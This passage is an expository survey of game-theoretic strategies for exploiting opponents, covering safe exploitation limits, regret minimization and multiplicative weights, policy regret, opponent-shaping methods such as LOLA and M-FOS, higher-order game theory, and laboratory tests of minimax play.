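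In larger games, the trade-off between gain and risk can suggest a limit. Against one Leduc opponent who called too often, Li and Huang found that a restricted response with w = 0.5 earned 46% of a best response's gain while being only 6% as exploitable. Exploiting the opponent further would have added much more risk for each extra chip won. Against a mildly flawed opponent, however, the limit of 0.15 allowed almost no gain, so a limit that suits one opponent may be of little use against another.

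The limit can also depend on evidence about the opponent. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011), the player keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability, and exploits only after enough observations. The player still has to choose a limit, but sets it as a confidence level, which is easier to interpret than a number of chips.

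In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini separate the player's confidence in a prediction from the risk the player will tolerate. Watching the opponent can improve the confidence estimate, but the tolerable risk depends on the player's circumstances. For example, a player with only 50 chips to lose has good reason to set a lower limit than Li and Huang's, which allows an expected loss of 50 chips after 334 hands.

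## The view that low regret should replace equilibrium as the aim

A player who exploits within a limit still has to choose the limit and build a model of the opponent. Researchers in online learning, the study of repeated decisions without a reliable forecast, do without both. They judge a player after the match, by comparing the player's total with what the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. The difference is the player's regret. If the row player uses the mixes r₁ to rₙ over n rounds and the column player uses c₁ to cₙ, then

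regret = max over r of [E(r, c₁) + … + E(r, cₙ)] − [E(r₁, c₁) + … + E(rₙ, cₙ)]

Suppose the column player in the running game picks L in 60 rounds out of 100. Playing T throughout would have earned 60 × 2 − 40 = 80. An equilibrium player expects to earn 20, so their regret is 60.

On this view, a player should aim for regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Equilibrium play does not achieve this against the 60% player, because its average regret stays at 0.6 per round however long the match lasts.

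A player with low regret also earns at least the value of the game, v, per round in the long run. The equilibrium strategy is one of the fixed strategies used to measure regret, and it would have earned at least v in every round. The best fixed strategy would have done at least as well, so the player's total over n rounds is at least nv minus the regret. Against an opponent with a lasting bias, the player's average payoff approaches that of a best response.

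### Hannan and Blackwell

Best-responding to a tally of the opponent's past moves does not keep regret low. A column player who knows the row player is doing this can make the row player lose 1 every round while choosing L about 40% of the time. Any fixed strategy would have earned about 0.2 a round against those same moves, so the row player's regret is about 1.2 a round.

The statistician James Hannan solved this problem in 1957 by smoothing the response, so that a small change in the record changes the player's probabilities only slightly. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) reports that few people knew the details for decades, perhaps because Hannan's writing was so cryptic. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s, and strategies with vanishing average regret are now called Hannan-consistent.

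*An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) gives a geometric way to achieve low regret. Its theorem covers games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, and shows when a player can steer the average list into a chosen region whatever the opponent does. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) applies the theorem to a list of regrets, one for each action. The player steers this list toward the region where no regret is positive. One such strategy, regret matching, plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

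For example, suppose that playing T in every round so far would have earned the row player 6 more than they actually earned, and playing B would have earned 2 more. These are the regrets for T and B, and regret matching plays T with probability 6/(6 + 2) = 3/4. If the column player picks L, this mix earns 1.25, so the regret for T rises by 0.75 and the regret for B falls by 2.25. Weighted by the current regrets, these changes cancel because 6 × 0.75 = 2 × 2.25. They also cancel if the column player picks R. Each round therefore moves the vector of regrets at right angles to its current direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, n such steps of length at most 3 lead no further than 3√n from the start, so the average regret per round is at most 3/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

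### Multiplicative weights

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give three reasons for not simply playing the equilibrium: the player may not know the payoffs, the game may be too large to solve, and the opponent may play badly enough to allow much more than the value. Their algorithm, now usually called multiplicative weights, works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
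2. In each round, play each action with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Score what each action would have lost in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply each action's weight by β raised to the power of its loss, where β is a number below 1, and repeat from step 2.

In rock paper scissors, the loss is 0 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 1 for a defeat. With β = 1/4, an action that would have won keeps its full weight, one that would have tied keeps half, and one that would have lost keeps a quarter. The table shows three updates, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat.

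| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Opponent's action | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | Rock | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | Scissors | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | | |

The player's expected total after three rounds is −0.14. Always playing rock or always playing paper would have earned 1, so the regret is 1.14.

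A β of 1/4 reacts too violently for a long match. To bound the regret for any β, follow the sum of the weights:

1. With k actions, the sum starts at k.
2. Each round shrinks the sum by a factor of at least 1 − (1 − β) × (the player's expected loss in that round), so a player who keeps losing soon has a small sum.
3. The sum can't fall below the weight of the best action, which is β raised to the power of that action's total loss.
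4. The player's total loss is therefore at most [ln(1/β) × (the best action's total loss) + ln k] / (1 − β).

A β near 1 brings the first term close to the best action's loss but makes the second term large. Freund and Schapire balance the two by setting β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / n)), which keeps the total regret below √(2n ln k) + ln k. The bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and it holds even if the opponent knows the player's probabilities in every round.

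In rock paper scissors the payoffs cover a range of 2, which doubles the bound to about 96 over 1,000 rounds and 940 over 100,000, or less than 0.01 a round in the longer match. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns 0.25 a round on average, or 250 over 1,000 rounds. The algorithm's expected total over those rounds is therefore at least 154, compared with 0 for equilibrium play.

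A low-regret player can lose early on. An opponent who can compute the weights will play scissors in round 3, just when the player favors paper. Against an opponent with a weak bias, the guaranteed total can also stay negative for a long time. If the best response earned only 0.025 a round, it would not become positive until about 14,000 rounds.

Roth (2026), in *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, emphasizes that a player can use multiplicative weights without knowing the payoff matrix, so long as the player learns after each round what every action would have earned. A player who sees only the payoff of the chosen action has a harder task. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, considers a player who sees the opponent's action and a noisy version of that payoff. Over n rounds, Zhang's algorithm falls short of the game's value by a total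 that grows only as (log n)², times a constant that depends on the game. If the player can't see the opponent's actions, a shortfall of order √n is unavoidable in some games. But Zhang measures the shortfall from the game's value, not from what the best fixed strategy would have earned, so the result doesn't guarantee any profit from a biased opponent.

### Limiting the loss to a constant

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ask whether a player who knows the equilibrium strategy can avoid the early loss and still profit from a biased opponent. They want the player to fall behind equilibrium play by at most a constant, however long the match, and to keep regret against the best fixed strategy at about √n.

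Rock paper scissors has no gifts, so a player who plays safely cannot depart from equilibrium. But a player who is willing to lose even a small fixed amount can start exploiting the opponent. Suppose the player sets aside a fund of 0.1 for the whole match and suspects that the opponent favors rock. In each round, the player plays paper with probability w and the equilibrium mix otherwise, where w is half the current fund, up to a maximum of 1. The player's expected gain is w if the opponent plays rock, −w if the opponent plays scissors and zero if the opponent plays paper. The player adds this amount to the fund after each round.

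Against an opponent who always plays rock, the fund grows by half each round and passes 2 after eight rounds. The player then plays paper every time and wins 1 a round for the rest of the match. If the opponent always plays scissors instead, the fund halves each round, and the player never loses more than 0.1 in total. If the initial fund were zero, w would stay at zero.

Müller and colleagues apply a similar idea when the player doesn't know which action to favor and sees only their own payoffs. The player combines the equilibrium strategy with a learning algorithm much like multiplicative weights:

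1. Compute R, a bound on the learning algorithm's regret. With k actions, R = √(2n ln k) / δ, where δ is the smallest probability that the equilibrium strategy gives to any action.
2. In each round, follow the learning algorithm with probability α and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. Start with α = 1/R.
3. After each round, estimate the loss of every action by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the action played, and counting zero for the others. These estimates are right on average.
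4. If some action's estimated lead over the equilibrium strategy exceeds 2R, double α (up to 1), restart the learning algorithm and measure the lead afresh.
5. Once α reaches 1, follow the learning algorithm for the rest of the match.

With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, this player never expects to fall more than 1 behind equilibrium play. In the first phase, the learning algorithm can fall behind equilibrium by at most R, and the player follows it only 1/R of the time, so the player risks at most 1. The phase ends only when some action has beaten equilibrium by 2R. The learning algorithm is within R of that action, so it has beaten equilibrium by at least R, and the player, following it 1/R of the time, has gained at least 1. The player risks 2 in the second phase and 4 in the third, but has already gained at least 1 before the second and at least 3 before the third, so the expected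 net loss is still at most 1.

For the second goal, the regret bound is roughly √n / δ, so it is weaker when the equilibrium strategy rarely uses some action. A player who stays close to such a strategy rarely tries that action and learns little about it. Müller and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. In their example, one action always loses 1/2 and the other loses slightly more or slightly less on average. If the equilibrium strategy plays the second action with probability δ, a player who may lose only a constant amount can't try it often enough to find out which. The regret is then at least of order √(n/δ), which leaves a gap between the proven limit and the best known guarantee.

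If the equilibrium strategy never uses an action, the player can leave that action out and apply the method to the rest. The bound on losses still holds, but the player can exploit the opponent's errors only with the remaining actions. If the equilibrium strategy always plays a single action, the method can't exploit any errors.

Keeping the loss constant also makes for a slow start. In a million rounds of rock paper scissors against someone who always plays rock, the values in the proof give R ≈ 4,450. Paper scores 0.5 more per round than the equilibrium mix on the 0-to-1 scale, so each doubling takes nearly 18,000 rounds. The player would follow the learning algorithm full time only after about 230,000 rounds.

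Müller and colleagues saw gains much sooner in their experiments, which used 1,000-round matches of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. They matched their method, an equilibrium strategy and a standard learning algorithm against one another. Neither their method nor the equilibrium strategy lost money, and both won a good deal from the standard algorithm.

They also tried three flawed opponents. One played the equilibrium strategy except that it always bet with a jack, the lowest card. Equilibrium play won nothing from this opponent. The new method matched equilibrium play at first, then began to win at close to the best possible rate. It did much the same against an opponent that bet or called only with a king or queen. Against one that played at random a fifth of the time, it did only slightly better than equilibrium play. The standard algorithm learned to exploit all three but lost money first.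 These results support the theory, although the game is tiny, each match was run only five times, and none of the flawed opponents adapted.

### When both players learn

If both players keep their regret low, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) relies on the standard result that if each player's average regret is at most ε, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching from the pair of average strategies. The row player's average payoff is within ε of the payoff from the best reply to the column player's average strategy, and the column player's is within ε of the payoff from the best reply to the row player's. The row player's payoffs under these two best replies therefore differ by at most 2ε.

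Freund and Schapire also derive the minimax theorem from their bound. Suppose the row player could get ε more by moving second than by moving first. Let the column player use multiplicative weights while the row player best-responds to each mix. The row player then averages at least the payoff from moving second, but the column player's low regret keeps that average close to the payoff from moving first. In a long enough match, the average is less than ε above the payoff from moving first, which contradicts the assumption.

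The players' round-to-round strategies may never settle. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a broad family of low-regret methods, including multiplicative weights, with probabilities that change continuously. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, then from almost every starting point, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. In a zero-sum game, these methods can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

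In the running game, suppose the row player starts by playing T 60% of the time, the column player starts by playing L 40% of the time, and both learn at the same speed. Their probabilities then follow the game's cycle of best replies, each moving between about 22% and 60% forever. Over a full cycle, both probabilities average exactly 40%, and the row player earns 0.2 on average.

A measure of the players' combined distance from equilibrium stays constant, so the cycle doesn't shrink. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this distance to the energy of a physical system such as a frictionless pendulum. Play can be even less stable when players update in separate rounds with a fixed step size. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how multiplicative weights then drifts away from equilibrium until players almost abandon some actions,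 even if the equilibrium uses them all. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), the players' average strategies approach equilibrium while their current strategies move away from it.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues observe that researchers often treat the convergence of averages as further evidence for equilibrium as a prediction. It is good evidence about long-run frequencies, since two low-regret learners will, over many rounds, play each action in roughly its equilibrium proportion. But it gives neither player a reason to use the equilibrium mix in the next round. Whenever the row player's probability of T reaches 60%, an opponent who knew this could hold the row player to an expected payoff of −0.2. The convergence also depends on both players having low regret. Against a column player who picks L with 60% probability every round, a low-regret row player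 ends up playing T almost every round.

Some newer algorithms make the strategies themselves converge, not just their averages. In *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) add a small pull toward a reference strategy, which stops the cycling and brings play close to equilibrium. Periodically resetting the reference to the player's current strategy then brings play to an exact equilibrium. Low regret is therefore enough to bring two learners' average strategies to equilibrium, but whether they ever play it depends on the learning rule.

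### Regret and the opponent's record

Freund and Schapire's guarantee of nearly the game's value holds against any opponent, including one who reacts to the player. But the comparison with the best fixed strategy is harder to interpret when the opponent reacts. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that the usual definition of regret treats each action's payoff as depending only on the round, and ignores how the player's earlier actions affected the opponent. Regret therefore holds the opponent's whole record of play fixed, much as Nash's definition holds the opponent's strategy fixed.

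Against a column player who uses fictitious play, a row player who always plays T soon faces only R and loses 1 a round. B would have earned 1 a round against the same moves, so the regret is 2 a round. But always playing B would not have gained the row player that 2, because the column player would have answered with L and the row player would still have lost 1 a round.

A player with low regret can also have missed a chance to earn more. If a fictitious-play opponent ends up choosing L 40% of the time, every fixed strategy would have earned 0.2 a round against those choices. A row player who earned 0.2 a round therefore has no regret, but could have earned 1.4 a round by predicting each choice.

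Müller and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their result. A biased opponent might switch to the equilibrium strategy as soon as the player starts to exploit the bias, and the expected gain would disappear. They leave open how far a player can combine their two goals against such opponents. To know what the player could have gained, one has to work out how the opponent would have reacted to a different strategy. A measure called policy regret does this.

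## The view that one should plan for how the opponent will react

A player who chooses a best response to an opponent's habit assumes that the opponent will keep the habit afterwards. In the blog post *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor calls this assumption extremely questionable. Best-response reasoning, Diffractor writes, supposes that one can choose independently of the other player, "without them catching on and changing what they do in response". The assumption is especially odd in a theory where each player can read the other's plans.

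In a two-player zero-sum game, this criticism doesn't affect the minimum payoff that the equilibrium strategy guarantees. A column player who learns the equilibrium mix still concedes 0.2 a round, because no reply concedes less. To earn more than this minimum, a player has to consider how the opponent will respond to being exploited, and whether taking less now would let the exploitation last longer.

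### An opponent who notices

Suppose the running game lasts 1,000 rounds and the column player starts by picking L 60% of the time. If the row player uses T with probability above 0.6, the column player notices after 50 rounds and switches to the equilibrium mix for good.

Always playing T earns 0.8 a round for 50 rounds and 0.2 a round for the other 950, or 230 in total. Equilibrium play earns 200. Playing T with probability 0.6 earns only 0.4 a round, but the column player never reacts, so the total is 400. (A row player who knew all this could switch to T for the last 50 rounds and earn 420.)

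Ordinary regret is a poor way to rank these strategies, because it compares each player's earnings with what a fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's recorded play. Policy regret instead uses what the fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it.

| Row player's strategy | Total | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T with probability 0.4 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
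| T with probability 0.6 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Always T | 230 | 0 | 170 |

The player who always chooses T has no ordinary regret, since nothing would have done better against a column player who picks L 60% of the time for 50 rounds and 40% of the time after that, but the row player caused that change. The player who earns 400 has an ordinary regret of 400, because T would have earned 800 against the same column moves. The column player would not have made those moves if the row player had always played T.

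Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret for this reason in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). They point out that the usual definition of regret evaluates alternative actions as if the opponent still reacted to the ones the player really took. An algorithm can then achieve low regret by provoking the opponent into play against which every action does badly. Such an algorithm, they write, is only learning "how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, which it does not in the example above.

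### Why low policy regret is impossible in general

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent whose later play depends entirely on the player's opening move. The running game has a version of the same problem, with two possible column players:

- One rewards B. If the row player opens with B, this column player picks R forever, so B earns 1 a round. If the row player opens with T, this column player uses the equilibrium mix forever.
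- The other rewards T. If the row player opens with T, this column player picks L forever, so T earns 2 a round. If the row player opens with B, this column player uses the equilibrium mix forever.

The row player opens with T with some probability p, chosen before learning anything about the opponent. Against the column player who rewards B, the row player falls short of the best fixed action by at least 0.8p per round on average. Against the one who rewards T, the shortfall is at least 1.8(1 − p). For any p, at least one of these average shortfalls is 0.55 or more per round, however long the match lasts.

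These opponents are contrived, but real opponents may also react in ways that a player can't undo. In the 1,000-round example, the row player can only find out whether the column player will notice by playing T for 50 rounds, and by then any change is permanent. If the column player never reacts, always playing T earns 800 instead of 400. So the row player should try T unless they are more than about 70% sure that the column player will notice.

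In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) mention the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that isn't zero-sum. No algorithm can guarantee a best response both to someone who always cooperates and to someone who cooperates until either player defects. A player who defects to find out which one they face may already have ended cooperation for good. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore give guarantees only for certain classes of opponent, such as those who react to a limited stretch of past play and those who learn a best response. Their algorithm starts with the plan that would earn the most if the opponent belonged to the right class, and moves to less ambitious plans if the rewards fall short.

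Low policy regret is possible against an opponent with a short memory, because the effects of a bad experiment wear off. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt an ordinary low-regret algorithm:

1. Divide the match into batches of equal length, longer than the opponent's memory.
2. Let the algorithm choose one action, and play it throughout the batch.
3. Give the algorithm the average result of the batch as if it were the result of a single round.

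Suppose the opponent remembers five rounds and each batch lasts 100 rounds. In the first five rounds of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch's action. In the other 95, the opponent plays exactly as they would if the player had always used the current action. The average payoff over the batch is therefore close to what the player would earn by always using that action.

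Batching slows learning, because the algorithm gets only 10,000 results to learn from in a match of a million rounds. With well-chosen batches, policy regret grows roughly as n^(2/3) over n rounds, whereas ordinary regret can grow as √n. The method can be used without knowing how long the opponent's memory is, but its guarantee gets weaker as that memory gets longer. It doesn't protect against an opponent who changes strategy permanently.

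### The limit against a low-regret opponent

If the opponent has low regret, even perfect planning can't gain much. Suppose the row player's mixes over n rounds average to a mix r, and let f be the floor of r.

1. Some single column, played in every round, would have conceded exactly nf, because the total against a fixed column depends only on the row player's average mix.
2. The column player's regret is the amount by which they did worse than the best fixed column. They therefore conceded nf plus their regret.
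3. No mix has a floor above the value v, so the row player's total is at most nv plus the column player's regret.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove this limit and show that it can fail in games that aren't zero-sum, where a player can sometimes gain a fixed extra amount in every round by steering a common type of low-regret learner.

For example, suppose the column player in the running game uses multiplicative weights with Freund and Schapire's setting for a 1,000-round match. By their bound, the column player's regret stays below about 114, so the row player can't expect to earn more than 314, even with complete knowledge of the algorithm. Over 100,000 rounds, the row player can gain at most about 0.01 a round above the value. A column player who uses fictitious play has no such protection, and a row player who predicts each choice can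 earn about 1,400 in 1,000 rounds.

The second step of the proof also gives an exact formula, which Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, use as a budget:

row player's total = nv + column player's regret − n × (exploitability of the row player's average mix)

The row player who earned 400 above used T 60% of the time, a mix with an exploitability of 0.4. The column player could have won 0.2 a round by always picking R, but lost 0.4 a round instead, so their regret was 600. The formula gives 200 + 600 − 400 = 400.

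A low-regret opponent's regret per round shrinks toward zero, so the row player's average mix must approach equilibrium, or the row player will end up with less than the value of the game. Any lasting advantage must therefore come from when the row player plays T and B.

### Playing against a known learning rule

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies how much a player can gain within this limit against an opponent who uses multiplicative weights. It finds two sources of gain, both easy to see in the running game.

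One source of gain against a learner is its early mistakes. Suppose the game includes the third column, which pays the row player 1 in both rows, and the column player starts by choosing each column a third of the time. The row player can use the equilibrium mix and gain points while the column player learns to avoid the third column. If the learning rate is η, the row player gains about ln(3/2)/η in total over a long match. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 4 points, however much longer the match lasts. The original game lacks this column, so equilibrium play gains nothing from a learner there.

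The other source is the learner's delay. Suppose the column player in the original game starts with equal weights on L and R, learns from the row player's mixes, and again has a learning rate of 0.1. This means that each point by which L has outperformed R multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 1.105. The row player alternates between two mixes that average out to the equilibrium mix:

1. The row player plays B. The column player picks L half the time, so B earns 0. L does better than R by 2 points for the column player, who now picks L 55% of the time.
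2. The row player plays T with probability 0.8, which earns 0.5 against 55% L. This time R does better by 2 points, so the column player goes back to picking L half the time.

The row player averages 0.25 a round, compared with 0.2 for equilibrium play, because the column player always adjusts to the previous round. In general, Assos and colleagues show that alternating in this way gains an amount proportional to ηn over n rounds, provided that some equilibrium strategy leaves the learner with two best responses whose payoffs differ against at least one of the actions that strategy uses.

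The row player can do a little better by choosing the best response to the column player's current probabilities in every round. After the first round, the row player's choices repeat the cycle T, B, T, B, B, which earns about 0.27 a round, or 271 over 1,000 rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains why this short-sighted plan works well in zero-sum games. A best response to the learner's current mix earns at least v in every round, and no plan can earn more than nv plus the learner's regret over n rounds. The simple plan therefore falls short of the best one by at most that regret. In games that aren't zero-sum, a player may have to accept losses now to lead the learner toward play that earns the player more later. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan for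 those games unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A learner can't easily remove both sources of profit, because learning more slowly reduces the gain from delay but prolongs the early mistakes. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends both results to a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. The learner's best choice is a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, which balances the two losses, but an opponent who knows the rule can still gain on the order of √n.

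Noise doesn't necessarily protect the learner either. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* gives the example of a goalkeeper who learns from inaccurate records of where a penalty taker has kicked before. If the goalkeeper's learning rate falls over time, a kicker who uses one fixed mix can gain at most a constant amount, under fairly mild conditions. But a kicker who knows the learning rule can actively exploit it, and in some cases gain an amount of order √n without seeing the noise.

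These advantages are small in a long match, and they require detailed knowledge of the opponent's algorithm. A player who misidentifies the algorithm can lose all of them. The alternating plan above averages −0.8 a round against an opponent who knows when each mix is coming, one point below the value of the game. The opponent can answer B with L, which gives the row player −1, and the 80% T mix with R, which gives −0.6.

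### Simple reaction rules

Planning pays far more against an opponent who follows a simple rule. Blum and Dutz (2024), in *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, consider games like rock paper scissors, in which every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. Their player doesn't know which actions beat which, and never learns who won a round. The opponent knows the game but follows a fixed rule without randomizing. If the player knows the rule, they can still win nearly every round:

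| Opponent's rule | Most rounds not won, with k actions | With 3 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the player's last action | k + 1 | 4 |
| Beat the action the player has used least | 3k − 1 | 8 |
| Repeat after a win, otherwise move to the next action in a fixed order | 2k² − 2k + 1 | 13 |

Against an opponent who always beats the player's last action, the player tries each action once and records the reply, which shows what beats that action. After the player plays rock, the opponent will play paper, so the player chooses scissors. The opponent then plays rock, so the player chooses paper, and so on.

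The second rule in the table is a version of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an action is "overdue". If the player stops playing rock, the opponent keeps playing paper in anticipation of it, and the player can win every round with scissors. Blum and Dutz also show how to beat an opponent who plays whatever would have done best against the player's whole history, although their bound on the early losses against this opponent grows exponentially with the number of actions.

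Equilibrium play in rock paper scissors earns nothing from any of these opponents. But the results depend on knowing the opponent's rule. An opponent who plays whatever beats the player's last action in ordinary rock paper scissors makes the same moves as one who plays whatever loses to it in a version with wins and losses reversed. A player who can't see the payoffs can't tell these cases apart, and the reply that wins in one loses in the other. Blum and Dutz show that the player then can't guarantee a positive average, although either opponent is easy to beat once identified.

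### Opponent shaping

In machine learning, opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on how a learning opponent will play later. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They compare it with a naive learner, which repeatedly adjusts its strategy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA player assumes the opponent is a naive learner and takes the opponent's next adjustment into account.

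In the running game, a naive row player changes p, the probability of T, in proportion to 5(q − 0.4), where q is the probability of L. A naive column player changes q in proportion to −5(p − 0.4). If s is the size of the column player's adjustments, LOLA changes p in proportion to

5(q − 0.4) − 25s(p − 0.4)

The added term is the effect of p on the column player's next adjustment, multiplied by what that adjustment is worth to the row player. It always pulls p back toward 0.4, because the column player adjusts to exploit any departure from equilibrium. Looking one step ahead therefore leads the row player toward the equilibrium strategy. Foerster and colleagues found the same in repeated matching pennies, where two LOLA players converged to equilibrium but two naive learners didn't.

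Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, argue that LOLA is too short-sighted. Their method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. After each episode of play, M-FOS takes both players' current strategies as input and outputs its own next strategy, while the opponent updates by its usual rule. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total reward over 100 such updates. It doesn't need to be given the opponent's learning rule, since it can learn by trial and error how the opponent responds.

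The table shows average payoffs in matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and equilibrium play earns 0. The M-MAML method chooses a good starting strategy and then learns naively.

| Method | Against naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0 |
| LOLA | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| M-MAML | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Naive learner | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

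LOLA gradually approaches equilibrium against the naive learner, so its advantage disappears. M-FOS instead keeps the naive learner cycling between strategies and anticipates each change. LOLA also tries to shape its opponent's learning, but it loses almost as much to M-FOS as the naive learner does.

The M-FOS scores come from the better of two training methods. The other scored 0.13 against the naive learner and 0.10 against LOLA. M-FOS also had the advantage of training against each opponent and seeing its exact strategy. The match was short as well. Over 100 updates, an average of 0.20 adds up to 20, and even multiplicative weights, a low-regret algorithm, guarantees only that a player will lose no more than about 25 over 100 rounds of matching pennies. The results show that an opponent can exploit a learner's delay, but not that the gains would last against a low-regret learner.

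Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the approach to small language models. Their shaping model was given a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes of 20 rounds, while its opponent updated after every episode. It learned to exploit the opponent in matching pennies and in two games that aren't zero-sum.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports mixed results from attempts to reproduce earlier work on shaping in games that aren't zero-sum. LOLA's scores closely matched the published ones. M-FOS reached the target in two of three runs against a naive learner, but in only one of three against a copy of itself. Reciprocator, another method, succeeded in all eight runs with the released code but failed in all eight with the formula in the original paper.

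LOLA assumes that the opponent is naive, so when both players use it to shape each other, both are wrong. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant" because each player expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. A player could instead assume that the opponent uses LOLA, but an opponent who reasons the same way will no longer be using it.

### Strategies that respond to strategies

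Diffractor arranges these ways of thinking in levels. At the lowest level, a player simply acts. One level up, a player uses a reaction rule, which turns the opponent's planned play into a reply. A planner chooses an action with the opponent's reaction rule in mind. Above the planner is a player who chooses a reaction rule for the incentives it gives to planners, and the levels continue without end.

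In the running game, suppose the column player best-responds to any mix. A planner who knows this will choose the equilibrium mix, because each mix then earns its worst-case payoff and the equilibrium mix has the highest one. If the column player instead reacts only when T is used more than 60% of the time, the planner chooses T with probability 0.6 and earns 0.4 a round. The equilibrium strategy is therefore the right plan when the opponent always notices and reacts, but a cautious one when the opponent sometimes doesn't.

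A column player who foresees this plan can pretend to be inattentive. They pick L 60% of the time until the row player settles on playing T with probability 0.6, then switch to R. The row player now loses 0.2 a round until they notice. Each player can gain by reasoning one step further than the other, but a player who returns to the equilibrium mix and keeps the draws hidden cannot be pushed below the value of the game.

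If one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies determine what both will do. The higher player examines the lower player's rule and responds to it, and the lower player can then respond to that response. This fails when both players are at the same level, because each needs to know the other's choice before making their own. If both try to work out the other's level and go one higher, they never finish. Diffractor also considers giving each player strategies at two neighboring levels, but the result can then be worked out in two ways, which may give different answers.

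Nisan, in *My take on higher-order game theory*, looks for beliefs that remain correct when both players act on them. In matching pennies, for the reason Foster and Young gave, this is possible only if both play heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. Even this depends on what players do when indifferent. If one of them always plays heads then, no consistent beliefs exist. Nisan suggests that tiny errors in the players' beliefs could produce the required randomness, but describes the theory as unfinished.

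Another proposal, which Diffractor credits to a researcher named Vanessa, has the players repeatedly revise their strategies in response to each other. It then picks a pair of strategies at random, weighted by how often each pair comes up in the long run. This can handle players at the same level, although Diffractor says little is known about it. The resulting strategies may also be correlated, as if both players could see the same coin tosses, whereas the equilibrium guarantee depends on random draws that the opponent can't see.

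In a zero-sum game, the two players cannot both get more than they can guarantee for themselves, so if two planners at the same level each expect to profit from the other's reactions, at least one of them is wrong.

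## Whether human opponents make mistakes that can be exploited

If opponents always played equilibrium strategies, a player would give up nothing by doing the same. Every argument for departing from equilibrium therefore assumes that real opponents make mistakes and that a player can find them soon enough to profit. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in students playing simple games and in professional athletes.

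### Averages and order in the laboratory

Early laboratory tests did not support the theory, and by the mid-1960s researchers had almost stopped running them. Barry O'Neill revived the subject in 1987 with a card game in which players can only win or lose, so attitudes to risk don't matter. Each of the two players holds an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and they choose a card at the same time. The first player wins if both choose the joker, or if neither does and the cards differ. Otherwise the second player wins. In equilibrium, both choose the joker 40% of the time and each other card 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds.

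O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play 105 rounds each. In both roles, the overall share of jokers was within about four percentage points of 40%, and the first players won about 41% of rounds. This looked like good evidence for equilibrium play.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, examined the order of the choices in the same data. They found that students' choices depended strongly on their own earlier choices, and that several students also responded to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the students did not expect their opponents to play minimax. The students also did not move closer to minimax play as they gained experience.

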